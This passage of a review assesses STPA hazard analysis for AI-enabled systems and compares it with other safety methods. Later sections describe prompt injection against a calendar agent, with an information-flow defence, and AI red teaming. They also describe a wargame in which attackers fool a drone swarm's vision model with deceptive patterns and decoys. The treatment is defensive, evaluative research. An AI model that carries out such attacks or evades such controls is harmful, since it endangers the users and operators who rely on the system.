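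*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, argues that the root cause of a model's error may lie in its architecture, training or data collection, and that engineers can't fully understand such causes by studying only its failures in operation. On this view, analysts who can't see inside a model should at least examine how its developers made it. The survey proposes a variant of STPA called DeepSTPA and demonstrates it on cases including an automatic emergency braking system.

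Senczyszyn and colleagues try to learn about the model by experiment. They divide a mission into phases, vary the conditions in each phase, and look for patterns in what goes wrong. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. To test how it avoided obstacles, they had it fly past a tree in winds of different speeds:

| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
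|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In the 9 m/s wind, the drone's main problem was steering too weakly or too strongly. The researchers added training in stronger winds but have not yet published the results. They acknowledge that their tests show correlations rather than the causes of the network's decisions, that the tests may miss rare cases, and that a simulation may differ from a real forest.

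They also conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, which their results don't support. A success rate of 95% means one flight in 20 failed. The 20 successful flights in still air are also weak evidence of safety, since a drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the researchers had listed as a hazard at the start.

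Amazon Robotics is designing a system to catch a model's errors during operation. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to robots that carry goods around warehouses where people also work. The analysis identifies nine UCAs. In one scenario, with 15 people and eight other robots nearby, the robot takes 116 milliseconds to process the scene, which exceeds the 100-millisecond limit for ordering a stop even though every component meets its own specification. In another, new lighting reduces the model's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off any alarm.

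Negri proposes a supervisor, a separate controller between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It would monitor the sensors and look for unfamiliar inputs and falling accuracy. It could then slow the robot, whereas the existing safety logic can only leave it running or stop it. Negri matches the supervisor's design to all eight requirements from the analysis, but this does not measure its performance. In March 2026 the company was still developing the supervisor and had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

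### Three kinds of model

How much opacity matters depends on the model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, compared three systems that differ in how easily people can interpret them and in who acts on their output:

| System | Model | Who acts on the output | Examples of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies | Linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements | A doctor decides whether to test and treat | Death or injury; the doctor's reputation |
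| Personalised insulin doses for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | An insulin pump, with no person in between | Death or injury; comfort and autonomy |
| Pictures for planning videos | A generative model that turns text into images | An artist chooses what to use | Creativity; diversity |

The study found that the four steps of STPA apply to all three of its case studies, but that analysts have to interpret them differently. It presents its adaptations as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

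In step 1, PHASE counts poor performance and social harms as losses, along with death and injury. It draws the system's boundary around the work of building and using a model rather than around the model itself. Developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them. For the image generator, "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary because people could use the demo for almost anything, so the researchers narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard. Within that boundary, people control the prompt, the filters that block harmful images, and the decision to publish.

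The adaptation to step 2 is probably the most useful. An AI system's place in the control structure can change even when its software stays the same. Doctors normally treat the sepsis warning as advice and remain in charge. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning system becomes their controller. Analysts using PHASE draw a component's role according to how people use it in each setting. At the clinic, the agent would become the nurses' controller if the manager told them not to overrule it without written reasons.

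In step 3 the researchers sort UCAs into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and coordination failures. A badly chosen threshold for an image filter belongs to the second group, and a team that receives incomplete safety requirements belongs to the third. These groups may help an analyst recall UCAs, but they classify UCAs partly by cause, and Leveson and Thomas leave causes to step 4.

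For step 4, PHASE adds scenarios in which a model's capabilities or uses change faster than the safeguards around it, for example through retraining. Rismani and colleagues say traditional STPA doesn't typically consider this because its users apply it to systems with fixed capabilities. That seems overstated, since the handbook already requires a new analysis after planned changes and leading indicators for unplanned ones. But a separate category may still help, because people who use a product built on someone else's model may not consider that its abilities can change.

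The evidence behind the three cases is uneven. For the sepsis warning, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and had one preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist. The insulin system analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image generator analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Such a check can show that a hazard is real, but it favours hazards that were already known. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, which is too few to show whether other analysts would get similar results.

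### Harms to patients and suspects

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) focuses on social harms from two systems used in the United States. One scores patients for their risk of misusing prescription drugs, and the other helps police match photographs of suspects to a database. The researchers had no direct access to the scoring system or to the police version of the face recognition software, so they worked from manuals, patents, testimony and earlier studies. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert studied the scoring system. Four of them, including the STPA expert, also worked on the face recognition study.

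Many US states adopted the drug scores in response to deaths from opioid overdoses, but the model is meant to reduce diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. The team noticed this mismatch almost as soon as they asked what losses the system should prevent. Less diversion doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, because a patient whose doctor refuses a prescription may buy something more dangerous on the street. In national figures, opioid prescribing and diversion fell while the overdose death rate rose. These trends are consistent with the team's concern but don't show that the scores caused any deaths.

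Other researchers had already discovered this mismatch, but Jatho and colleagues argue that STPA has an advantage because they found the mismatch in the first steps of the analysis, while the earlier discovery took a lot of research. This is weak evidence, since the team had read research on these scores and may have known what to look for.

Tracing the control loops produced a less obvious scenario. The programmes also add up the scores of each doctor's patients, which puts pressure on doctors who treat many high-risk people. A doctor might turn away a patient who needs treatment to keep this total down. The patient's score might be accurate and the doctor's response to it predictable, so an analyst who measured only the model's accuracy would not see the problem.

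The scores are not very accurate either. Jatho and colleagues cite research by Kilby on a model built from similar data. Only 11% of the patients in the top 1% of scores needed help, and they made up 37% of all the patients who did. Among 100,000 patients, the 1,000 with the highest scores would include 110 who needed help and 890 who didn't. Another 190 or so who needed help would have lower scores. STPA gave the team a way to connect these figures to what doctors and pharmacists might do.

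For face recognition, the team treated the developers as a controller and their decisions as control actions, so choices that seem purely technical became entries in a grid. For example, the database's photographs become outdated as people age if the developers don't update it, but updating it can let in mislabelled or tampered photographs. Updating and not updating can therefore both be unsafe, as with the clinic's urgent list. The team also replaced the question about duration with one about degree, because a match threshold can be too low or too high but can't last too long.

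The analysis listed 21 hazards and 32 UCAs. In one scenario, an innocent person resembles the suspect, a witness mistakenly confirms the match, and the police make an arrest. The team writes that the analysis produced this scenario mechanically, but acknowledges that such failures were already well known. Some of the hazards, such as mislabelled photographs and operator error, are what Leveson and Thomas would call causes, and the list is about twice as long as the handbook advises. The study shows that STPA can organise known social harms and link them to particular decisions, but it offers much less evidence that STPA finds unknown ones.

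### Systems that use language models

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses software at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports about their customers. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and another looks for similar problems among different customers, so that executives hear about shared risks early.

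Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and listed 69 loss scenarios linked to UCAs, 86 other scenarios, and more than 100 possible remedies. But they produced many of the scenarios by applying the same few types of cause to every control structure, so the totals depend partly on how finely they divided the system and don't measure how much they learned. One of the most useful findings was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports, a hazard unrelated to either model. Improving the software would not recover a risk that nobody had written down, so the remedy was guidance for the managers.

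Some newer work concerns retrieval-based systems, which search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to a language model before it answers. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers a question-answering system for military planners, whose orders can run to more than 100 pages. Schulker found plenty of general advice about AI safety but no obvious way to tell which parts applied to this use.

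Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, offer testers a shorter starting point. Working in support of the US Defense Department, they combined STPA with published lists of generative AI hazards and reduced the results to six "critical hazard scenarios". They then rated each one for a fictional tool that helps analysts study business competitors:

| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the work | Ways to test for it |
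|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content | High | Moderate | Simulated attacks; published test results for the model |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Simulated misuse |
| The system gives unacceptable content in reply to a harmless request | Low | Low | Attempts to provoke such content; published test results |
| A poor answer goes unnoticed | High | High | Trials with users; checks of the answers and of the passages retrieved |
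| A user can't correct a poor answer | Low | High | Trials with users |
| A user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Trials with users |

The ratings would differ for other tools. A public chatbot, for instance, would attract more malicious users. The last column is more generally useful. It lists only user trials for the last two scenarios, so a company that tested only the language model would learn nothing about those scenarios. The fourth scenario also depends partly on people, because an answer that contradicts its sources does less harm if the tool displays those sources and someone reads them.

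Charnetzki and Pomales adopted this approach because even experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch. A ready-made list makes this easier but defeats part of the purpose of STPA, since analysts who begin with six familiar scenarios may stop there. None of the six directly covers a late or missing answer. That gap may matter little to someone studying competitors, but at the clinic the analysis would miss the case of a patient whose urgent message the agent never escalated.

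### From hazards to rules about data

An agent with tools can do more damage than a system that only answers questions, but its tools also give designers a place to intervene. Doshi and colleagues, whose calendar agent revealed a private medical appointment, want to enforce the data rules they derive with STPA through information flow control, an established technique for preventing programs from leaking data. It would work as follows:

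1. Every tool carries labels for what it can do, such as reading data or sending it outside the company. Each item of data that a tool returns also has labels, which record whether it is private and whether it comes from a trusted source.
2. The labels stay with the data. Anything derived from a private item is at least as private as the original.
3. When the agent tries to use a tool, separate software intercepts the request before the tool runs. It compares the labels on the data with what the tool can do and who would receive the result.
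4. The software allows the request, blocks it or asks the user. A label such as "unsure" leads to a question.

In the calendar example, the email that mentions the appointment inherits the appointment's "private" label, so the software blocks it. Because the software checks only the labels, planted instructions can't make it ignore the rule. It also doesn't have to recognise that the appointment is sensitive, which a second language model checking the agent's emails might fail to do.

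The second step is difficult because a language model works from all the text in front of it. Once the agent has read the calendar, anything it writes might derive from the appointment. Even the new time of the work meeting derives from it, because the agent moved the meeting to make room for the treatment. Under the strictest reading, the software would block every email that announced the new time, although another rule requires the agent to tell all attendees.

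Developers therefore need exceptions. They could allow emails that follow an approved template, hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or ask the user to approve the message. A template that gives only the new time would still reveal that the user was busy at noon, which most people would accept. But the software can't determine what is harmless, so developers have to judge that for each exception.

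Someone also has to supply the labels. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that currently makes such labels optional and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would make them compulsory. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but toolmakers on an open market might label theirs carelessly or dishonestly, so the researchers suggest using only trusted suppliers or requiring someone to certify the labels.

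Most research on information flow control for agents has focused on prompt injection. The hazard analysis starts more broadly, from what users and their colleagues value, so it also produces a rule against a leak that involves no attacker. Doshi and colleagues limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise rules for an agent that might do anything. When they published the proposal in January 2026, they had not yet built the software that would intercept the requests. They still plan to measure how often it would block useful work or ask so many questions that users stopped reading them.

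## Comparisons of STPA with other hazard-analysis methods

A case study that uses only STPA can't show whether another method would have found the same problems, so researchers have to apply both methods to the same system. They have done this for aircraft, cars, trains and spacecraft, and most report that STPA found more. However, many of these researchers also helped develop STPA, and few had a good way to measure how well each method did.

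### The FAA evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the most prominent comparison. About 20 of its specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation regulators (EASA and ANAC), the United Nations aviation body ICAO, and NASA. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe the procedure:

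1. Early participants wrote down the questions that an evaluation of STPA should answer.
2. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments.
3. They compared their findings with the conclusions of those assessments.
4. Only then did they see records of what had gone wrong with the systems in service. Neither they nor the teams that did the standard assessments had known about these events.
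5. They answered the original questions in a survey.

vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, give an example. A piece of engine software shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust, for instance when pilots abandon a takeoff. In flight, the same command is a UCA. The software concludes that an engine is stuck when the actual thrust is high and the commanded thrust is low. With STPA, the analysis showed that the software could shut down both engines, with nothing broken, if pilots moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The likely reason is that an engine takes time to slow down, so its thrust stays high for a moment after the command has dropped. The analysis also revealed a single failure, and a combination of two failures, that could shut down both engines.

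Software of this kind shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016, causing only delays. In 2018 it did so again and left an aircraft stuck on a runway. The crew could not restart the engines, and mechanics found no broken parts. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

Keeping these events from the participants reduced the risk of hindsight bias but did not remove it, because Thomas, who helped develop STPA, already knew about them. According to an appendix to the FAA report, engineers at Rolls-Royce had used STPA to find flaws in a similar system by 2014, and in 2023 Thomas had presented the match between those flaws and the two later events. An organiser who knows where a flaw is can unintentionally steer participants towards it, even just by choosing which system they analyse.

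That choice also meant the older methods could not outperform STPA, because they had already missed these flaws. A fairer test would also include flaws that the standard assessments had caught, to see whether people using STPA would miss any. Two of the three flaws involve failures, which fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are designed to find, so the original analysts may have used the standard methods badly. Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many participants found each flaw, or how many of the participants' other findings matched nothing that happened in service.

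The survey results, which vanHoudt and Thomas give in full, were strongly favourable:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does STPA address important gaps in current approaches? | 94% |
| Will it produce important safety insights beyond those of current processes? | 100% |
| Is it a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about automation or software? | 100% |
| Is it a stronger way to bring human factors into a safety assessment? | 87% |
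| Would it catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice? | 69% |
| Does it offer something beyond current practice for future technologies, such as increasing autonomy? | 87% |
| Should safety assessments include it? | 87% |
| Will they? | 75% |

When asked about the 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed twice, 6% answered no and 25% did not answer, partly because some had missed part of the discussion. The percentages fit a group of 16 (15 of 16 is 94%, and 11 of 16 is 69%), so each person probably accounts for about six percentage points. About 70 FAA staff in three earlier classes had also said that the agency would benefit from STPA, although one was unsure how an oversight organisation would use it directly.

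These opinions come from people who had just taken a course in one method. They are good evidence that experienced regulators find STPA sensible and can learn enough of it to get results, but much weaker evidence about autonomy, because the engine example involved conventional software. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the projects were limited in scope, that nobody applied STPA to a full certification project, and that the agencies took no official position.

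### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis (FTA) under more equal conditions. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS, the aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and they did not know the hypotheses.

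The task was to identify safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

| | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA scored significantly higher than both FTA (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021) on the researchers' measure of effectiveness, but it also took significantly longer. The students rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA, though the three methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use.

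Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of all existing requirements that a group finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if the researchers counted a requirement twice when two groups found it, or if no two groups ever found the same one, which is hard to believe. With double counting, three groups that each found every requirement would score 33% apiece. The 44% therefore means that the students wrote down more requirements with STPA, not that they missed 56% of the requirements.

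The sample is also only nine reports, because the 21 students worked in groups that each wrote one joint report per task. Every figure in the table is an average of three reports. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Still, the study's result deserves some weight because this is the only one here that randomly assigned people to groups and rotated the methods between systems.

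Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is less efficient than FMEA and FTA, but they judged efficiency only by the time taken. Dividing the first row by the third gives 0.38 percentage points per minute for STPA, 0.35 for FMEA and 0.26 for FTA, so the students worked longer with STPA but also wrote down slightly more per minute.

### An FMEA that found much the same

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a much closer result. It compares the methods on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and then brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, a testing consultant with experience of safety-critical systems, then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results. Neither had a time limit, and they roughly estimated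 that the two analyses took about the same time.

Sulaman then matched the two lists and sorted the hazards into five types: component interaction errors, software errors, human errors, single-component errors, and errors in the system as a whole. The researchers chose these types because STPA's developers say it finds more hazards involving interaction, software and people. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

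One reason may be that Beer's FMEA was a modern one that included software and considered causes ranging from faulty interfaces and signals between hardware and software to attacks on the system. An experienced analyst who considers all of these is already looking beyond the failure of individual components. The study's weakness is that only one person used each method, so the effect of the analyst's skill cannot be separated from the effect of the method.

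Neither study supports the strongest claims that STPA saves money or time. The students took about a quarter longer with STPA than with FMEA, and Sulaman and Beer noticed no major difference. By contrast, Leveson (2024) describes the new systems-based techniques as "orders of magnitude less expensive", and the FAA report cites the defence company L3Harris as finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA. Experts analysing a complicated aircraft may save that much.

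### Google's four incidents

Google first used STPA in 2020. In a pilot study it published in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months analyzing the reliability of its services. They identified defects and judged that finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

This is encouraging, but a count of incidents that would have been prevented is weak evidence. An engineer who knows how a system failed can easily recognise the cause in a list of scenarios, especially if the scenarios are broad. Before the incident, that scenario would have been one of many, and somebody would have had to take it seriously, prioritise it over other work, and find a fix that worked. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding a defect in time was 80%, of managers prioritising it 70%, and of the fix working 80%. Multiplying these gives about 45%, so the expected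 number of prevented incidents would fall from four to 1.8.

The pilot also had no comparison group. Two good engineers would have found defects too if they had spent five months rereading old incident reports or doing an FMEA.

Google's later accounts have the same problem. In an article published by USENIX, Google's engineers report that analyses taking weeks of an engineer's time have revealed hundreds of scenarios, many of which the company then addressed. They illustrate the method with a 2021 outage that they already understood. Slides from SREcon (2025), an engineering conference, show a navigation app with the caption "This incident never happened". Nobody can check whether the analysis prevented an incident, because the defect might have stayed harmless for years anyway.

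Google's pilot could still have been worth the money. Preventing one major outage would have justified it if such an outage costs more than a few months of two people's time. But this supports careful hazard analysis in general, since any method that found the same defect would have been worth as much. To test STPA in particular, Google could give old design documents to two teams that don't know what happened later, with one using STPA and the other a different method, and then count all later incidents, including those neither team foresaw.

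### Nobody has the full list of hazards

Without a list of the true hazards, researchers fall back on substitutes, and each substitute has a bias.

Some comparisons check the methods' results against events in service, as the FAA did. Thomas had earlier used the same approach with a cooling system, which separate teams of professionals analysed with STPA, FTA and FMEA. According to the FAA report, only STPA revealed the design flaws that later led to catastrophic events. Flaws identified this way are certainly real, but they are few, and a method can find the one that caused an accident while missing ten others that have not caused one yet.

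Other comparisons use one method's categories to score another. Johnson (2017), also cited in the FAA report, compared STPA with functional hazard analysis (FHA), in which analysts list a system's functions and ask what happens if each is lost or goes wrong. Separate expert teams applied the two methods to an uncrewed aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. Johnson then looked at nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers. The FHA covered none of the scenarios in five of these types, which held about 45% of the total, and missed 55% of those in the other four. Overall, it found about a quarter of the scenarios. However, Johnson's work extended STPA to coordination problems, so the scoring concentrated on what the extension was meant to find.

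A third substitute is an expert benchmark. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other methods that also treat work as a system. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the risks in the benchmark and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. STPA also scored best on a coefficient that combines the two kinds of error. Few other comparisons count false alarms, which matter because a team that must check hundreds of irrelevant scenarios will have less time for the important ones. But the benchmark is itself an analysis, so if an analyst finds a real risk that its makers overlooked, that risk counts as a false alarm.

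The lack of a complete list of the flaws in a design is not a good reason to reject STPA, because nobody has one for FMEA or fault trees either. But testing the claim that STPA finds more of those flaws requires at least a partial list. Researchers could create one by planting flaws in a design, then count how many each team finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

### The results depend on the analyst

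McCormack and colleagues had one analyst for each of their four methods, so their ranking may partly reflect differences between the analysts. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, describes the lack of evidence on reliability and validity as a long-standing problem for systems methods in general. Researchers have tested whether analysts got the same results on a second attempt and whether those results agreed with a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and those of two similar methods were no better.

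Part of the difficulty of STPA is drawing the control structure, on which the rest of the analysis depends. Trainers at Google found it very hard to teach people to draw a useful one in a two-day workshop, especially how to choose the right level of detail. Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large projects, and that success is limited without one.

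This may well be true, but it makes STPA harder to test. Supporters can blame a novice team's poor results on the lack of a facilitator, while sceptics can attribute a facilitated team's good results to the facilitator rather than to STPA. The obvious solution is to give every method an equally experienced expert, as Thomas reports doing for the cooling system. The FAA report also says that practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the Rolls-Royce engine control, but it doesn't say how many tried, and this result also comes from Thomas.

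FMEA and fault trees also depend on the analyst. Supporters of STPA still need to show that its guidance makes different analysts agree more often than they otherwise would.

### STPA gives no probabilities

STPA, like STPA-Sec, has no rating step. A fault tree can help a company decide what to fix first if the parts have known failure rates.

The usual reply is that probabilities for software and people are mostly guesses. One participant in the FAA evaluation wanted to challenge probabilistic methods for human risk, arguing that a number for human performance is misleading and ignores context.

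In their FMEA, Sulaman and colleagues rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three ratings to get a risk number between 1 and 125. A software defect that stops the driver from taking over the brakes scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker who poses as one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Both got the highest severity rating, and the researchers call the second number misleading. The attack scored low because they put its probability at 0.01%, although an attacker can choose to make it happen.

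The example shows that a bad number can be worse than none, but designers still need priorities. Without numbers, they may choose the scenarios that are most vivid or cheapest to fix. A reasonable compromise is to rank scenarios by the severity of the loss first, and to calculate probabilities only for hardware with measured failure rates.

### Enthusiasts do most of the evaluating

Sulaman and colleagues point out that the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had presented STPA or helped develop it. Ishimatsu and colleagues compared STPA with the fault trees used in certifying HTV, a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and reported that it identified every cause in the fault trees as well as others. Fleming and colleagues applied it to a new procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the official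 documents. In both cases, people who believed in STPA were analysing something that others had already analysed.

The analyses that STPA is compared with can also be weak. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment, and concluded that STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted. Participants in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion among safety specialists, pointed out that Leveson's team had redone a worked example from the guide. One participant considered this a normal way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. An example written to teach a procedure is probably less thorough than a real assessment. The same caution applies to flight testing, where Eisen's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, compares STPA with test hazard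 analysis. Experts using that method brainstorm, frequently starting with a copy of the report from an earlier programme, and almost any systematic procedure ought to improve on that.

The FAA report lists 60 uses of STPA in aviation, from companies including Boeing, Embraer and Honeywell. Most of the entries refer to talks at the annual workshops for STAMP and STPA users, where engineers who had tried STPA and given up would have little reason to speak. None of the 60 summaries describes a hazard that another method found and STPA missed.

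Supporters of STPA have a partial answer. A new method needs experts to apply it properly, and at first the only experts are the people who developed it. Many of the 60 entries also come from companies that pay for their own analyses and gain nothing from praising STPA. Both points are fair, but they would be more persuasive if the independent results agreed more closely with the developers' results. McCormack and colleagues ranked STPA first, while Sulaman and colleagues saw little difference. Supporters of each method could do their own analysis of a system chosen by a neutral party, who would also judge the results.

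### Where the methods overlap

Despite these problems, the comparisons agree reasonably well about which hazards each method suits. Analysts can use any of the methods to find a single failure with an obvious effect, such as a brake that does not respond. Sulaman and colleagues note that analysts consider only one cause at a time in an FMEA, so they tend to miss combinations. A fault tree can cover combinations if the analyst has chosen the right top event. STPA works best for hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as those caused by a missing requirement or by a mismatch between a pilot's understanding of what the aircraft is doing and the computer's model of it.

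The helicopter maker Bell planned to add its STPA findings to its existing safety analyses. According to the FAA report, Bell's experts found that some of the unsafe behaviour STPA had revealed would not fit into methods like FHA, because those methods allow for only certain kinds of cause. This is stronger evidence of a real difference between the methods than a longer list of findings from STPA would be.

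STPA also has gaps. MacCafferty and Bumgardner (2024), in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, used it to plan tests of a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320. They say it taught them more about the aircraft, made testers and system experts work together, and revealed risks they might otherwise have missed. But learning and applying it took a lot of time, and they had trouble identifying specific hardware and software failure modes. That trouble seems to conflict with the HTV study's claim that STPA finds everything a fault tree does. The two studies may have needed different levels of detail. "The motor does not respond" is enough for a loss scenario, but a test engineer may need to know which connector is likely to come loose.

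So it makes sense that engineers use several methods when they have the resources. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which describes how the company assesses its driverless cars, lists STPA alongside FTA and FMEA and recommends it for dangerous interactions that are not obvious. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) proposes combining the two methods after two independent teams analysed the same autonomous ship concept. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used UFoI-E, which traces uncontrolled flows of information and energy.

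## Tests of the security analysis against attackers and past attacks

Researchers can test a security analysis in two ways that don't require a complete list of hazards. They can ask people to attack the system and see what the analysts overlooked, or check the analysis against a past attack. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried the first with a wargame about drones, and two researchers at MIT tried the second using the hack of a Jeep.

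In such exercises, a red team plays the attacker and a blue team plays the defender. The terms come from American military war games, according to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In cybersecurity, a red team is made up of people with hacking skills who try to break into a particular system, but the term's meaning is less settled for AI.

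### What AI red teams tend to attack

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming in cybersecurity. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing on the scope with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for weak points, or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. The cybersecurity papers covered more of these steps, but none described an attack on an AI component.

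Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams neglect the system and the harm it could do in the real world. Researchers who trick a model into producing forbidden content, for example, often don't consider whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. They concentrate on raising the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a forbidden response. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that the rate from one session may not be reproducible and suggests repeating the attempts.

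The first finding is partly circular, because a paper about red-teaming AI will almost always attack an AI component. The missing stages are more informative, although a company's red team may scan networks without publishing the work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes much the same criticism of a narrow technical focus.

Red teaming has begun to change as models have become agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises red teams to look for harmful actions across tools and sessions as well as harmful text, since an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool. But someone still has to decide which actions are harmful. At the clinic, a red team that hadn't seen UCA-11 might not think of removing a message from the urgent list as an attack.

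### A wargame about a drone swarm

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame in which both sides use system theory. In the scenario, drones patrol the edge of a military base, and one operator supervises the swarm through an AI agent. The operator tells the agent what to achieve, and the agent sends mission commands through a server that gives it access to its tools. Flight control software steers the drones, and a computer vision model looks for intruders. Alerts and reports on the drones' status go back to the operator.

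The blue team knew the design and used STPA-Sec. The red team had only an outsider's knowledge, so it followed a modified version:

| Step | Blue team (defenders) | Red team (attackers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | List the losses and hazards | Choose the losses and hazards to cause |
| 2. Control structure | Draw the system's control structure | Work out what any system of this kind must do, and sketch a structure from that |
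| 3. Unsafe control actions | Find the commands that could lead to a hazard | Do the same with incomplete knowledge |
| 4. Attack scenarios | Find attacks that could cause those commands, and prefer defences that work against several | Find such attacks, prefer those that would work on many designs, and list what to find out first |

For step 2, the red team used a design method by the researcher Poh. It reasoned that the system must plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable and on its route, and recognise what to report. The blue team's design included all five responsibilities. They were probably not hard to guess, because a patrol drone can hardly do without any of them, but the result still suggests that keeping a control structure secret gives only limited protection.

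Both teams listed the same four losses: death or injury, damage to equipment or property, failure to defend the base, and disclosure of sensitive information. The blue team listed death or injury first and disclosure last, while the red team listed disclosure first and failure to defend the base second. The order may not be a ranking, but it could matter if defenders run out of time before they reach the loss that attackers want most.

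The teams also agreed on most hazards. The blue team missed one of the red team's six, a drone becoming uncontrollable. It arguably covered this hazard indirectly, since its list included a drone hitting something and a drone falling into an enemy's hands, and either could result from a loss of control. A separate entry would have given the blue team more reason to look for ways that control could be lost.

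Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks that lead to the same unsafe control action, in which a drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present:

- **Disguise.** Intruders pass as friendly forces. The blue team had planned a system of visual tags to identify its own people, so the attack fails.
- **Deceptive patterns.** Intruders carry patterns that make the vision model overlook them. The blue team had considered special training for the model and filtering of its input, but the outcome needed a practical test.
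- **Decoys.** Drones automatically leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so a decoy draws one away from the real intruder. The blue team had no defence, and the attack succeeds.

The decoy is the most instructive of the three because it can work even when the vision model makes no mistake. The drone does what its designers intended, much like the computer in the English reactor. A red team that attacked only the vision model might never have found this weakness.

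In all, the red team proposed 21 attacks:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had the blue team anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 yes, 7 partly, 11 no |

### How far the 21 attacks can be trusted as a measure

The blue team anticipated 10 of the red team's 21 attacks, so it had probably thought of at most half the possible attacks, given that both teams used versions of the same method. The teams agreed more in the earlier steps of the analysis, where the blue team identified all four of the red team's losses and five of its six hazards. The step that produces the attacks depends most on the analysts' knowledge.

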